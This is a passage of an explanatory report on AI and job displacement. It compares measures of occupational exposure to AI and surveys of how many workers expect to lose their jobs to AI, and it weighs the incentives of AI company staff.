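# Job loss to AI over the next decade: what workers expect and what AI companies' own staff believe

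## What does it mean for AI to displace a worker?

Displacement by artificial intelligence is the loss of a job, or of most of its paid work, because AI does the tasks instead. The term covers an employee whose post disappears and a freelance translator who keeps her title but loses most of her commissions. Public concern grew after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. Such models are trained on vast amounts of text and can write, summarise, calculate and program. Newer ones can also carry out long pieces of work with little supervision. Many workers now think they could lose their job to AI, and many of the people who build it expect large job losses too. Discussing whether they are right requires clear terms, because AI can do much of what a job involves without anyone losing the job.

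### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from the task, meaning one unit of work within a job, such as drafting a contract or fixing a software fault. The standard U.S. list is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that divides more than 900 occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that "every job is a bundle of tasks." Radiologists, for example, read X-rays, but they also consult patients, manage staff and keep up with research. If software takes over reading X-rays, their job prospects depend a good deal on the other tasks.

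In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine, rule-bound work that computers took over in the following decades. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. In their account, software took over the accounting clerks' easier tasks, filing and basic arithmetic, and left difficult reconciliations that fewer people could do. Scanners and stock systems took over the inventory clerks' harder tasks, tracking and pricing, and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone could do.

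The pattern also holds across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, where a one-standard-deviation rise in the expertise a job required was associated with an 18% rise in wages. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with pay and employment both tending to fall in occupations that lost tasks and rise in those that gained them. So the number of tasks automated is a poor guide to what happens to the worker without knowing which tasks they are.

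Automation can even raise demand for the workers who remain. If AI halves the time a tax return takes, an accountant can charge less and more people may pay for one, though her total hours will fall unless customers buy at least twice as many returns. Demand can also rise in what economists call an O-ring job, where one badly done part spoils the whole. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In these jobs, the part people still do becomes more valuable once machines do the others well. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, cites work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb suggesting that employment in O-ring jobs may not respond until AI has reached every task to some degree.

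### Unemployment, hiring and pay

Displacement is an event in a person's working life, while unemployment is the state of having no job and looking for one, so the usual labour statistics capture displacement only indirectly. A displaced bookkeeper who starts elsewhere the next week may never appear in the unemployment figures, and one who gives up and retires has left the labour force. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, therefore track moves from work into unemployment and moves from work out of the labour force. Neither series identifies the cause, and people also lose jobs to recessions, mergers and bad managers.

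Slower hiring is harder to detect than layoffs. A firm that stops recruiting juniors because AI does their work dismisses nobody, but it leaves fewer jobs for people starting their careers. Anthropic points out that this need not raise measured unemployment in the exposed occupations, because many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation on record, and some stay in education or stop looking. Its economists therefore count new job starts separately.

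An occupation can also shrink without displacing anyone. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall from 1,613,400 in 2024 to 1,519,100 in 2034, a loss of about 94,000 jobs. It also expects about 170,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. Retirements alone could absorb the decline. Workers can also be harmed without job loss. Inventory clerks' pay fell while their occupation nearly tripled in size.

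### Four measures of exposure

Displacement is difficult to observe, so researchers often measure exposure, which is roughly how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Four measures of exposure matter, and they differ in the source of their estimates.

Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle do or greatly speed up. The scoring rule behind most current figures dates from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*; three of the four authors had posts at OpenAI. Human raters and the model GPT-4 gave each O\*NET task one of three main labels:

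- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can cut the time for the task by at least half, at equal quality.
- E2, exposure with further tools: the model alone cannot do that, but software built on top of it could.

Equal quality means that the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5, and an E0 task 0. An occupation's score, β, is the weighted average over its tasks. The lower bound, α, scores E2 tasks 0, and the upper bound, ζ, scores them 1. By these bounds, about 15% of tasks were exposed to a model alone, and between 47% and 56% were exposed once the extra software was included.

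The exposure rule measures whether AI can halve the time a task takes, not whether a worker loses a job. A worker may still have to spend the remaining time on the task, and Eloundou and colleagues state that exposure does not distinguish between technology that helps a worker and technology that replaces one. The half credit for E2 tasks, which depend on software that nobody had yet built, is also a convention, and it greatly affects how many workers count as exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used the 2023 scores to count the Americans in occupations with exposure above one half. The count was 5.5 million workers with no credit for E2 tasks, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Evidence about AI cannot settle which count is correct, because the choice depends on how much unrealised potential should count today.

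The 2023 scores are also old. They describe models of the GPT-3.5 generation, yet researchers were still using them in 2026. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), the same MIT team rewrote the rule for systems that can browse and operate office software. The team also found that when models judged tasks from memory alone, raising the setting that controls randomness from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels. Supplying news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace cut that share to below 1.6%. Consistent labels can still be wrong, though, and people who do the jobs have not checked even the team's later index.

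Observed exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that usage records show people already doing with AI. Anthropic introduced the measure in March 2026, using records from Claude. A task counts if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and has a 2023 score of 0.5 or more. Anthropic gives a task full weight when people hand over the whole task with little further input (automated use) and half weight when they work through it with the model (augmented use). Tasks that take more of the working day count for more in the occupation's average.

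Use of Claude is augmented when a person asks it to check a draft, explain something or refine an idea over several turns, and automated when the person gives it an instruction to carry out or replies only with small corrections. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), about 40% of queries in the ordinary Claude app were automated in August 2025, compared with 70% of those sent through the programming interface that firms use to build Claude into their own software.

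Observed exposure records how people actually use AI, but it misses some of that use. It covers only one company's product, so it does not count a lawyer's use of a specialised legal service. It also excludes any task that scored 0 in 2023, however often people now use Claude for it, so it still depends partly on the old theoretical scores it is meant to improve on.

The remaining two measures come from workers. Reported exposure is the share of their tasks that workers say AI could do alone today, and anticipated exposure is the share they expect it could do alone in 12 months. Anthropic asked about both in a survey launched in April 2026, with five answer options ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". The roughly 9,700 people in its analysis do not represent workers in general. All of them used Claude regularly, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of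 US employees. Reported exposure tended to be higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure.

An invented bookkeeper shows how this can happen without anyone being mistaken. Suppose her week divides equally among five tasks.

| Task | Theoretical | Observed | Reported | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording transactions | 1 | 1 (handed over) | Yes | Yes |
| Calculating interest and balances | 1 | 0.5 (done together) | Yes | Yes |
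| Compiling monthly reports | 1 | 0.5 (done together) | No | Yes |
| Issuing invoices | 0.5 | 0 (done in other software) | Yes | Yes |
| Settling a disputed bill by phone | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| **Exposure** | **70%** | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

The invoices explain much of the difference between the estimates. They count as half under the 2023 rule and in full for the bookkeeper, who sees her accounting package do them. They don't count in Claude's records because the package does them instead of Claude. Her forecast for next year can exceed the theoretical figure because that figure wasn't meant to cover next year's models.

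Real data on bookkeeping are less complete. Singulariki's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a web page that compiles public data on the occupation, lists the 2023 scores as 0.6 for a model alone, 0.8 when further software gets half credit and 1.0 when it gets full credit. In Anthropic's consumer data from January 2026, people handed over the task in about 50% of bookkeeping conversations and worked through it with Claude in 39%. Handing over a task is evidently different from doing without the bookkeeper, since for six of the most common bookkeeping tasks, a model that rated the conversations classified a person as still necessary at least 88% of the time.

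Measuring AI exposure by share of tasks can give a two-minute task the same weight as a two-day one. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated working time by combining O\*NET data on how often people do each task with a language model's rankings of which tasks take longer. They estimate that 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, mostly record-keeping and treatment plans, but that these fill only 16% of working time. For actuaries, 37% of tasks are exposed, but they fill 89% of working time. Bookkeeping clerks drop out of the 25 most exposed occupations when exposure is measured by time, because updating a record is quick and the less exposed parts of the job take longer. These hours are modelled and were checked against small groups of workers in five occupations, but the shifts are large enough to warrant caution about any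 ranking of "jobs most at risk".

### How the question shapes the answer

Surveys of job loss measure beliefs, and small changes in wording can change the results a lot. The most obvious example is the period a question covers. A worker who sees a steady 10% chance of losing her job each year should answer 10% for one year, 19% for two and 65% for ten, so a high ten-year figure and a low one-year figure may express the same belief.

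Surveys also differ in the form of answer they report. Hartley and colleagues asked US workers for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job "due to generative AI in the next two years". This subjective probability averaged 20%. Anthropic instead reports that 10% of respondents rated losing their job within 12 months as "likely" or "very likely". Neither figure can be converted into the other, because groups with the same average can differ in how many people consider job loss likely. If ten workers each put the chance at 20%, the average is 20% and probably none of them would choose "likely". If eight say 5% and two say 80%, the average is still 20%, but two would choose "likely".

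The questions also differ in which causes of job loss they cover. Anthropic's asked about involuntary job loss for any reason, followed by an open question about the reason for the forecast. Of those who thought job loss likely, 38% named AI, or about 4% of all respondents. Hartley and colleagues named AI in the question itself, which isolates the cause of interest but may lead people to give AI more weight than they would unprompted. They cite a 2024 New York Fed survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13%. Over two years that would be about 24%, so an average of 20% for AI alone leaves little room for all other causes. Either fear of job loss has risen sharply since 2024 or the question's wording accounts for part of the higher estimate, and these figures cannot separate the two.

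Answers about other people's jobs are also hard to interpret. Anthropic asked about a peer, a junior colleague and a senior colleague, and respondents worried more for others than for themselves, possibly because they were optimistic about their own prospects. Hartley and colleagues asked for the chance that "at least one" coworker would lose their job to AI, which is higher than any one coworker's risk even without such optimism. If 20 coworkers each face an independent 5% risk, the chance that at least one loses their job is 64%.

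Finally, it matters who is asked. In four of their six survey waves, Hartley and colleagues limited the question about losing one's own job to people who already used generative AI at work. In March 2026 they also asked other workers, except those who had never heard of generative AI.

### The people who build AI

In this report, an AI company is one that develops the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The term excludes a bank that uses such a model or a start-up that sells a product built on one. Staff at AI companies answer the same questions about jobs as everyone else, but they can use new models before the public does, often on their own work. They may therefore notice a change in what AI can do months before other workers. They also see these changes mainly in programming and research, which may be a poor guide to what AI can do in nursing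 or sales.

Staff at AI companies also have unusual interests. High pay makes a period without work easier to bear, and many hold shares in their employer that could gain value if its models replace a great deal of labour. An engineer could therefore lose her job to a model and end up richer for it. Staff might exaggerate job losses, because belief in powerful AI may be part of why they joined and a reputation for building it helps their company raise money. They might also understate the losses, since few people like to say that their own work will put others out of a job. Unlike a bookkeeper answering the same survey, they can also influence whether the forecast comes true.

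## How many workers expect to lose their job to AI, and by when?

In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, about 4% thought they were likely to lose their job within 12 months and named AI as the reason. In a survey of workers in four countries, 37% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years. Other researchers asked about the next two years and the next five, and across the four results, the share of people expecting to lose their job doesn't rise steadily as the period gets longer. The researchers surveyed different people, offered different ways of answering and counted the answers differently, so comparing the figures takes some arithmetic.

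### The next year or two

Anthropic asked about the shortest period. It approached a random sample of Claude users, linked their answers to records of their sessions between mid-May and early June 2026, and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. Of the roughly 9,700 people who remained, only 12% were women. Managers made up 23%, compared with 7% of US employees, and there were few drivers, builders or cooks. Anthropic ran the study on its own customers, and people who like Claude may have been more likely to reply.

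Nearly six in ten of these users expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks alone in 12 months, and over a third thought it would be able to do most or nearly all of them by then. The expected increase was about the same in jobs where people already use AI heavily, such as software engineering, as in jobs where they hardly use it, such as construction management.

Far fewer, 10%, thought they were likely to lose their own job for any reason, not just AI. Anthropic notes that this is slightly below the rate at which Americans lose jobs in a year, but most of its respondents do office work in stable posts, so 10% may still be high for people like them. More than a third thought their responsibilities were likely to change significantly. Asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said that it lacks the judgment and grasp of context their work requires.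 People who believe this can expect AI to do most of their tasks next year and still expect to keep their jobs.

US workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. The average was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. The figure for non-users comes from March 2026 alone, so we cannot tell from it whether their estimate has risen. The researchers surveyed 25,146 people, recruited through the survey company Dynata, in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, sex, education and race. Emergent Ventures and the Archbridge Institute funded the surveys.

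Hartley and colleagues describe 20% as slightly above the two-year rate of job loss from all causes combined. That comparison looks doubtful, because they also cite a US government survey in which 16% of workers lost a job in a single year. Over two years, the rate would be between 16%, if the same people lost their jobs in both years, and 29%, if each year's losses fell on workers at random. The average worker's estimate of the risk from AI may therefore be well below the ordinary risk of losing a job. Still, 20% is a lot to attribute to one cause, especially as the same researchers found no statistically significant rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

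### Five and ten years

Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports four waves of nationally representative data on employed Americans, collected between 2023 and early 2026 by Gallup, a US polling company that also sells management advice to employers. In most waves, 3% to 4% said their job was very likely to disappear within five years because of new technology, automation or AI. In the first quarter of 2026, about 19% said this was very or somewhat likely, and about four in five of them chose "somewhat likely". The question also covers technologies such as warehouse robots and self-checkout tills, so the share worried about AI alone is probably a little lower.

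*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey by the polling organisation More in Common of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. The survey ran in June and July 2026, with quotas for age, gender, education and region. Of the 7,106 respondents in the workforce, 37% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years (40% in white-collar jobs and 29% in manual and service jobs), and 60% did not think it likely.

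The 37% is an average of four national samples of about 2,000 people each, so it does not give the share for any real population. Denmark counts for as much as India, which has more than 200 times as many inhabitants.

More in Common recruited online, which in India reaches mainly educated people in cities. Of the Indian respondents, 77% had a degree and 84% did white-collar work, compared with 43% to 48% and 65% to 71% in the other three countries. The Indian respondents were also younger, at 34 on average, and more worried about automation. Jacobs therefore advises caution with several of the Indian results.

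The same problem affects the comparison between white-collar and manual workers. Going by the sample sizes, Indians make up roughly 29% of the white-collar group and 15% of the manual and service group. Some of the gap between 40% and 29% could therefore come from differences between India and the other countries. Jacobs does not break this result down by country, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

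Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs works both there and at the University of Oxford. An AI company has an interest in how the public sees its products, but it is hard to say whether it would prefer a high figure, which makes the technology look powerful, or a low one, which is reassuring. More in Common did the fieldwork, and the sampling problems probably matter more than the funding.

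### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from the length of the period. Suppose a worker thinks she has a 20% chance of losing her job within two years and expects the risk to stay constant. Her chance of keeping it is 0.8 after two years, 0.8^2.5 (about 0.57) after five and 0.8^5 (about 0.33) after ten. Her chance of losing it is therefore about 43% within five years and about 67% within ten.

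The ten-year figure of 67% assumes a constant risk, which may be a poor assumption for AI. A worker who expects models to keep improving should expect the risk to be higher in later years, which would put her figure above 67%. Another might expect employers to work out within a couple of years which jobs they can do without. He would consider himself fairly safe if he still had his job after that, so his figure would be below 67%.

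A second difficulty is that 20% is an average, and few workers may put their own risk at exactly that level. Hartley and colleagues found that 53% of people who did not use AI at work put their risk below 5%. For the whole group to average 18%, the remaining 47% must have averaged between 33% and 38%, so this minority accounts for most of the average. Among people who did use AI at work, 40% answered below 5%, so the other 60% must have averaged roughly 38% to 42%. One user in ten gave a figure above 50%.

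An invented group of ten workers with a similar spread of answers shows why this matters. Each of them expects a constant risk.

| Workers | Chance of job loss within two years | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Two | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| Two | 35% | 66% | 88% |
| One | 80% | 98% | almost 100% |
| **Average chance** | **20%** | **34%** | **46%** |
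| **Share who think job loss more likely than not** | **10%** | **30%** | **50%** |

The group's average is 20% for two years, the same as in the survey, but it rises to only 46% over ten years instead of 67%. This is because the most worried worker's estimate can barely go higher and the five calm workers' estimates stay low. The last row shows that one worker in ten expects to lose the job within two years and five in ten expect to within ten years, although nobody has changed their mind. A pollster could accurately report that these workers see an average risk of 20%, that 10% of them expect to lose their job, or that half of them do.

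For this reason, we cannot tell from the 20% in Hartley and colleagues' survey and the 37% in Jacobs's whether Americans are more or less worried than people elsewhere. To compare them, we would need each respondent's answer and some idea of what probability people mean by "somewhat likely", which may be 30% for some and 60% for others.

The conversion also leaves some disagreement between the surveys. In the invented group, 30% think they will probably lose their job within five years, whereas 19% of Gallup's respondents thought it at least somewhat likely, even though Gallup asked about all new technology. Answering with a number instead of words may explain part of the difference. Someone who feels fairly secure will often type 10 or 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, but may choose "not likely" from a list of words. Some people also type 50 when they have no idea. Both habits would raise the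 average in Hartley and colleagues' survey even if its respondents were no more afraid than Gallup's.

The questions also describe different events. Hartley and colleagues asked workers about losing their job, while Jacobs asked whether AI would replace it. A 60-year-old who is sure that AI will do her job by 2036, and that she will have retired by then, belongs in the 37% even though she does not expect AI to put her out of work.

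### Other countries and the trend since 2023

Surveys are available for more countries, but most use looser wording. S&P Global (2026) found that about half of adult internet users in China and the US agreed that AI might replace their job, as did about two-thirds in South Korea and India. A person who sees only a one-in-20 chance of this could reasonably agree that it "might" happen. The ranking of the countries is probably more informative than the percentages, although it may partly reflect who is online in each country.

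American surveys from 2026 show how much a question's wording can change the result. Early in the year, about 19% of workers told Gallup that technology was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Later in the year, 27% told Gallup they worried that technology could make their job obsolete (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). About half of the adults in S&P Global's survey agreed that AI might replace their job. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that 53% of Americans worried that AI could put jobs in their household at risk, which includes other household members' jobs as well as their own. About 3% of workers had already lost a job to AI, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

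The polling company Ipsos has the widest coverage. In 2023 it surveyed 22,816 adults in 31 countries, and on average 36% of workers expected AI to replace their current job, according to FM Business Daily's *One in three workers expect AI to lead to the loss of...* Ipsos (2024) again found 36%, across 32 countries. In another edition of its monitor, which specifies a five-year period, Ipsos found that more than a third of people at every income level were concerned about AI replacing their job, nearly twice Gallup's 19% for roughly the same period. The two results may both be right for the people they cover, because Ipsos polls online and includes many countries where people are more excited about AI than Americans are.

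In Ipsos surveys, an average of 57% of people expected AI to change their job in 2023. In spring 2026 the average was 62% among 23,532 adults in 32 countries, and the figure for Malaysia was 84% (Malay Mail, 2026). The list of countries differs slightly between the two years, so the five-point rise is modest evidence at best that more people now expect this.

Americans have become more pessimistic about both their own jobs and the wider job market. Saad reports that the share of US workers worried about their job becoming obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* shows that the share of adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs.

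In the available data, firm expectations of losing one's own job have moved much less than worry has. In most Gallup waves from 2023 onwards, 3% to 4% of respondents thought this very likely. But those data end in early 2026, while the surveys showing greater worry took place between June and September. People may have grown more anxious without becoming more convinced that they would lose their own job, or they may have become more convinced over the summer, and the next wave may show it.

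### Fear for oneself and fear for others

In Anthropic's survey, one of the few that allow the comparison, respondents were on average more worried about other people losing their jobs than about losing their own. Over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job in the next year above 60%, while only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own. Respondents in poorer countries were more worried both for themselves and for others.

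*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software engineers in 38 countries between May and November 2025. The engineers expected AI to redefine their role rather than replace it, and were moderately concerned that their job market would shrink. The sample was small and not random.

The surveys offer little evidence that people are deceiving themselves about their own risk. A junior colleague may be in more danger than the respondent, for instance because juniors do more of the work that AI does well. People can also expect fewer jobs in the country and still reasonably feel safe. If the US lost one job in ten over the next 20 years, the 71% in Pew Research Center's survey who expect fewer jobs would be right, and most of them could also be right to expect no trouble themselves.

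The comparison with a peer is a better test of optimism, because accountants cannot all be safer than the accountant at the next desk. But the people in Anthropic's survey all used Claude regularly, and many of their peers presumably did not. Of those surveyed, 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. If employers agree, these users have some reason to feel safer than their peers. To separate optimism from good judgment, researchers would have to ask a random sample of workers in the same occupation to make the same comparison, then follow them to see who lost their job.

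Jacobs found this gap in the UK and the US, where workers saw AI as worse for society than for themselves, but found the reverse in Denmark and especially India. He measured the personal threat with four questions, one of which asked whether AI would significantly change the respondent's job. Expecting such a change counted as a threat even if the worker looked forward to it, which may explain some of the reversal in India.

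Some workers in Jacobs's data expected AI to replace their job but also to have a positive effect on the availability of work in their industry. Among workers who expected AI to replace their job, 44% of those who mainly valued the work itself expected this positive effect, as did 48% of those who mainly valued the company of colleagues, 54% of those who mainly valued status, and 23% of those who worked chiefly for the pay. The first three groups may expect to find another job easily, or they may have understood "replace" to mean that AI would take over their present duties and leave them with new ones. In either case, the 37% who expect AI to replace their job within ten years include a good number of people who don't expect to end up unemployed.

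### What Claude users hope for

Anthropic ended its survey by asking people to "dream big" and describe the AI-shaped economy they hoped to see in ten years. They answered in their own words, and Anthropic used a classifier to sort the answers into themes, some under more than one. Because the question asked about hopes, the results don't show how many people expect theirs to come true.

Over half hoped for a future in which people still have worthwhile work, whether through meaningful work with AI, careers that still matter, or jobs in new industries. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their job and leave them more free time and more room for meaning outside work. The two groups must overlap, and their hopes are compatible as long as employers keep paying people once the tedious parts are gone. About a third hoped that the economic gains from AI would be shared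 widely.

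## Which workers worry most, and why?

On average, workers are more afraid of losing their jobs when AI could do more of the work. Hartley and colleagues split US workers by their occupation's theoretical exposure to AI. The more exposed group put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 21%, and the less exposed group put it at 16%. That gap is surprisingly small, and exposure can't be the main source of the fear when even less exposed workers see a sizeable risk. Seniority, treatment at work and, above all, use of AI also predict fear of job loss, although the findings about use seem at first to contradict each other.

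### Occupation and education

*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar pattern among Claude users. In December 2025, Anthropic asked 80,508 of them about their hopes and fears for AI, using Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude conducts the interview. Claude then inferred people's occupations from passing remarks and identified those who said that AI was already replacing their role or probably soon would. Their share rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. People in the most exposed quarter raised the worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

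These figures are less reliable than the sample size suggests because the questions were open-ended. An accountant who feared losing their job but talked about something else was counted as unafraid, and programmers may bring up their jobs more often than teachers simply because they use Claude at work. Gallup's data are better here because every worker answered the same question. In those data, Makridis also found more fear in occupations more exposed to AI, and the gap began to widen in early 2026.

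American workers without a degree were once much more concerned than graduates about technology replacing them, but by 2023 Gallup found similar levels of concern in both groups. The rise in worry that Gallup recorded in 2026 also occurred in both groups, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). It makes sense that graduates' concern caught up, because earlier machines mostly threatened routine manual and clerical work, whereas language models write reports and code.

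### Age, experience and country

Early-career workers in the 81,000 interviews were much more likely than senior ones to describe a threat to their job, though Anthropic could infer career stage for only about half of the participants. Among participants who specified who benefited from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

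Anthropic's later survey, which asked about jobs directly, also found the most concern among early-career workers. They gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Experienced workers were also especially likely to say that AI could never build trust or manage people. They may be right, since a senior lawyer spends more time advising clients than a trainee does, but they may also overrate the parts of the job that took them longest to learn.

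Americans under 30 are now about as likely as those aged 30 to 64 to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected this to happen over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024, according to Cross (2026), in *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey*. Pew asked about jobs in the country as a whole, which may be why the age gap is smaller than in Anthropic's data. The jobs website Glassdoor found that only a third of Generation Z workers spoke positively about AI's effect on the workplace, compared with 47% of those born between 1965 and 1980. CBS News' *Younger workers are more scared of AI than older employees, survey finds* reports that Glassdoor economist Chris Martin suspects the reason is that younger workers fear for their careers.

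Workers with long experience can also worry about losing work to AI. In *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI*, Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026) interviewed 21 professionals in India, aged 57 on average, who had taken or were seeking paid work between their main career and full retirement. Many doubted that their skills would stay relevant, and some felt that AI put them in competition with younger workers. They responded by offering strengths they thought came with seniority and by deciding carefully which parts of a job to give to AI. The sample is too small to show how common these fears are.

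Workers in poorer countries worry more, and they also think AI can do more of their work, by about 10 percentage points among Anthropic's respondents. The usual scores of theoretical exposure would predict the opposite, since they tend to be higher in rich countries. Anthropic suggests that workers with the same job title do different tasks in different countries, and that AI can replace more of the tasks done in poorer countries.

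### Do people become more afraid as they use AI?

Hartley and colleagues found that among Americans who use AI at work, those who used it ten more hours a week rated their risk of losing their job to it 3.2 points higher on average. They compared people within the same broad occupational group and adjusted for age, gender, race and education, so the result doesn't just reflect programmers using AI more than cooks. Allowing for sampling error, the difference is about 2.5 to 3.9 points.

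The relationship between hours of AI use and fear of job loss is clear but not very strong. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, which at this rate corresponds to only 1.6 points of extra fear. The gap between users and non-users is seven points, so most of it must come from something other than hours. Non-users also can't have gotten their fear from using AI at work. They may have heard about layoffs from friends or read about them. The preprint *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* investigates whether stories about AI can produce anxiety without direct experience.

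Frequent AI users also worry more in Gallup's panel. In most waves, workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as other workers to say that their job would very likely disappear within five years, and the gap reached 6.7 percentage points in 2024. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), a working paper on the same panel, estimates that frequent use raises this fear by about 3 to 12.9 points. The direction is well established, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which other differences between workers the statistical model accounts for.

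Hartley and colleagues think that people learn from using AI how much of their work it can do. They base this partly on the tasks people use it for. They split users at the median level of fear and compared the two halves:

| Task for which people use AI at work | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
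| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |

If the more fearful and less fearful halves are equal in size, about 57% of people who use AI for programming are in the more fearful half, compared with 41% of those who use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues' explanation is that people who use AI for a first draft see it as an aid, while people who watch it write working code see it doing the core of their job.

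This is plausible for programmers, but it fits the rest of the table less well. Writing is the core of many jobs. Lawyers and marketing agents are among the occupations that use AI most for writing, yet the lawyers who used AI put their risk at 11% and the marketing agents at 38% (only 14 marketing agents were surveyed). It is also unclear what people mean when they report using AI for speaking or equipment maintenance.

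Careless answers could produce part of the same pattern. People who type a random number from 0 to 100 will usually fall in the more fearful half, because most people give low numbers. If they also tick tasks at random, rare uses such as equipment maintenance will look more common among the fearful, and writing less common. Hartley and colleagues included several attention checks, which should limit the problem, but I trust the result for hours more than the explanation based on tasks.

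Fear may also lead people to use AI. A copywriter who thinks AI threatens her job has a good reason to learn to use it. A company in financial trouble may also push its staff to use AI while it prepares to cut jobs. Hartley and colleagues raise this second possibility when explaining why they don't use actual adoption to estimate AI's effect on employment.

### The optimists who hand over whole tasks

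Anthropic's survey seems to show the opposite of the American results. Respondents with a higher share of automated sessions, measured over up to 20 sessions each, were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job over the next year. They also expected more meaning, autonomy and human contact at work. The links were strongest for pay and finding a job.

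People whose AI use was more automated thought AI could do a larger share of their own tasks alone. Yet they weren't among the most frightened, so seeing AI do one's work doesn't seem to be enough to cause fear.

The two surveys asked different questions, which explains some of the conflict. Hartley and colleagues asked for the chance of losing a job, while Anthropic counted the people who expected a positive effect. Suppose that among 100 people who seldom hand over whole tasks, 30 expect AI to improve their job security, 60 expect no change and 10 expect AI to worsen it. Among 100 who often do, the numbers might be 40, 30 and 30. Anthropic would correctly find more optimists in the second group, even though that group also contains three times as many pessimists. A programmer could also think, without contradicting herself, that she may well lose her job and that she would quickly find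 a better one.

The samples also differ. Anthropic's included many managers, and in the 81,000 interviews most of the people Claude classified as managers were entrepreneurs building a business. Owners who give work to Claude keep the time they save, whereas employees who do so may show their employer that it needs fewer people.

In the 81,000 interviews with Claude users, people who reported the largest gains in speed were more worried about their jobs than those who reported modest gains. People whom AI had slowed down were also more worried than those with modest gains. Some of them were artists and writers who found AI too rigid for their own work but feared that they would have less work as its use spread. Anthropic also found pessimism about the displacement of artists in a smaller set of 1,250 interviews, although most topics in that set drew positive comments.

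Enthusiasts may be both more willing to hand over tasks to AI and more hopeful about the results. Anthropic tested this by controlling for how long people had used Claude.ai, assuming that early adopters are keener, and the estimates barely changed. The test is weak because recent users can also be enthusiasts, and some people who joined in 2023 may have kept their accounts because their employers expect it. Anthropic accepts that it can't rule out enthusiasm as an explanation.

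The American result and Anthropic's can also both be right because one concerns hours of use and the other concerns how people use AI. A translator who spends 20 hours a week revising text with AI has many hours of use but a low automated share. A shop owner who hands her accounts and newsletter over to AI on Monday morning has few hours but a high share. The American result predicts that the translator will be more afraid, and Anthropic's predicts that the shop owner will be more hopeful.

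I suspect fear depends largely on who benefits from the time saved. That would explain why fast users worry, why entrepreneurs may not, and why early-career workers, who less often see themselves as the beneficiaries, worry most. None of these surveys tested this directly. Hartley and colleagues asked users whether AI had done their latest task for them or had only helped, so their data could at least separate how people use AI from how many hours it saves them.

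### How employers treat people

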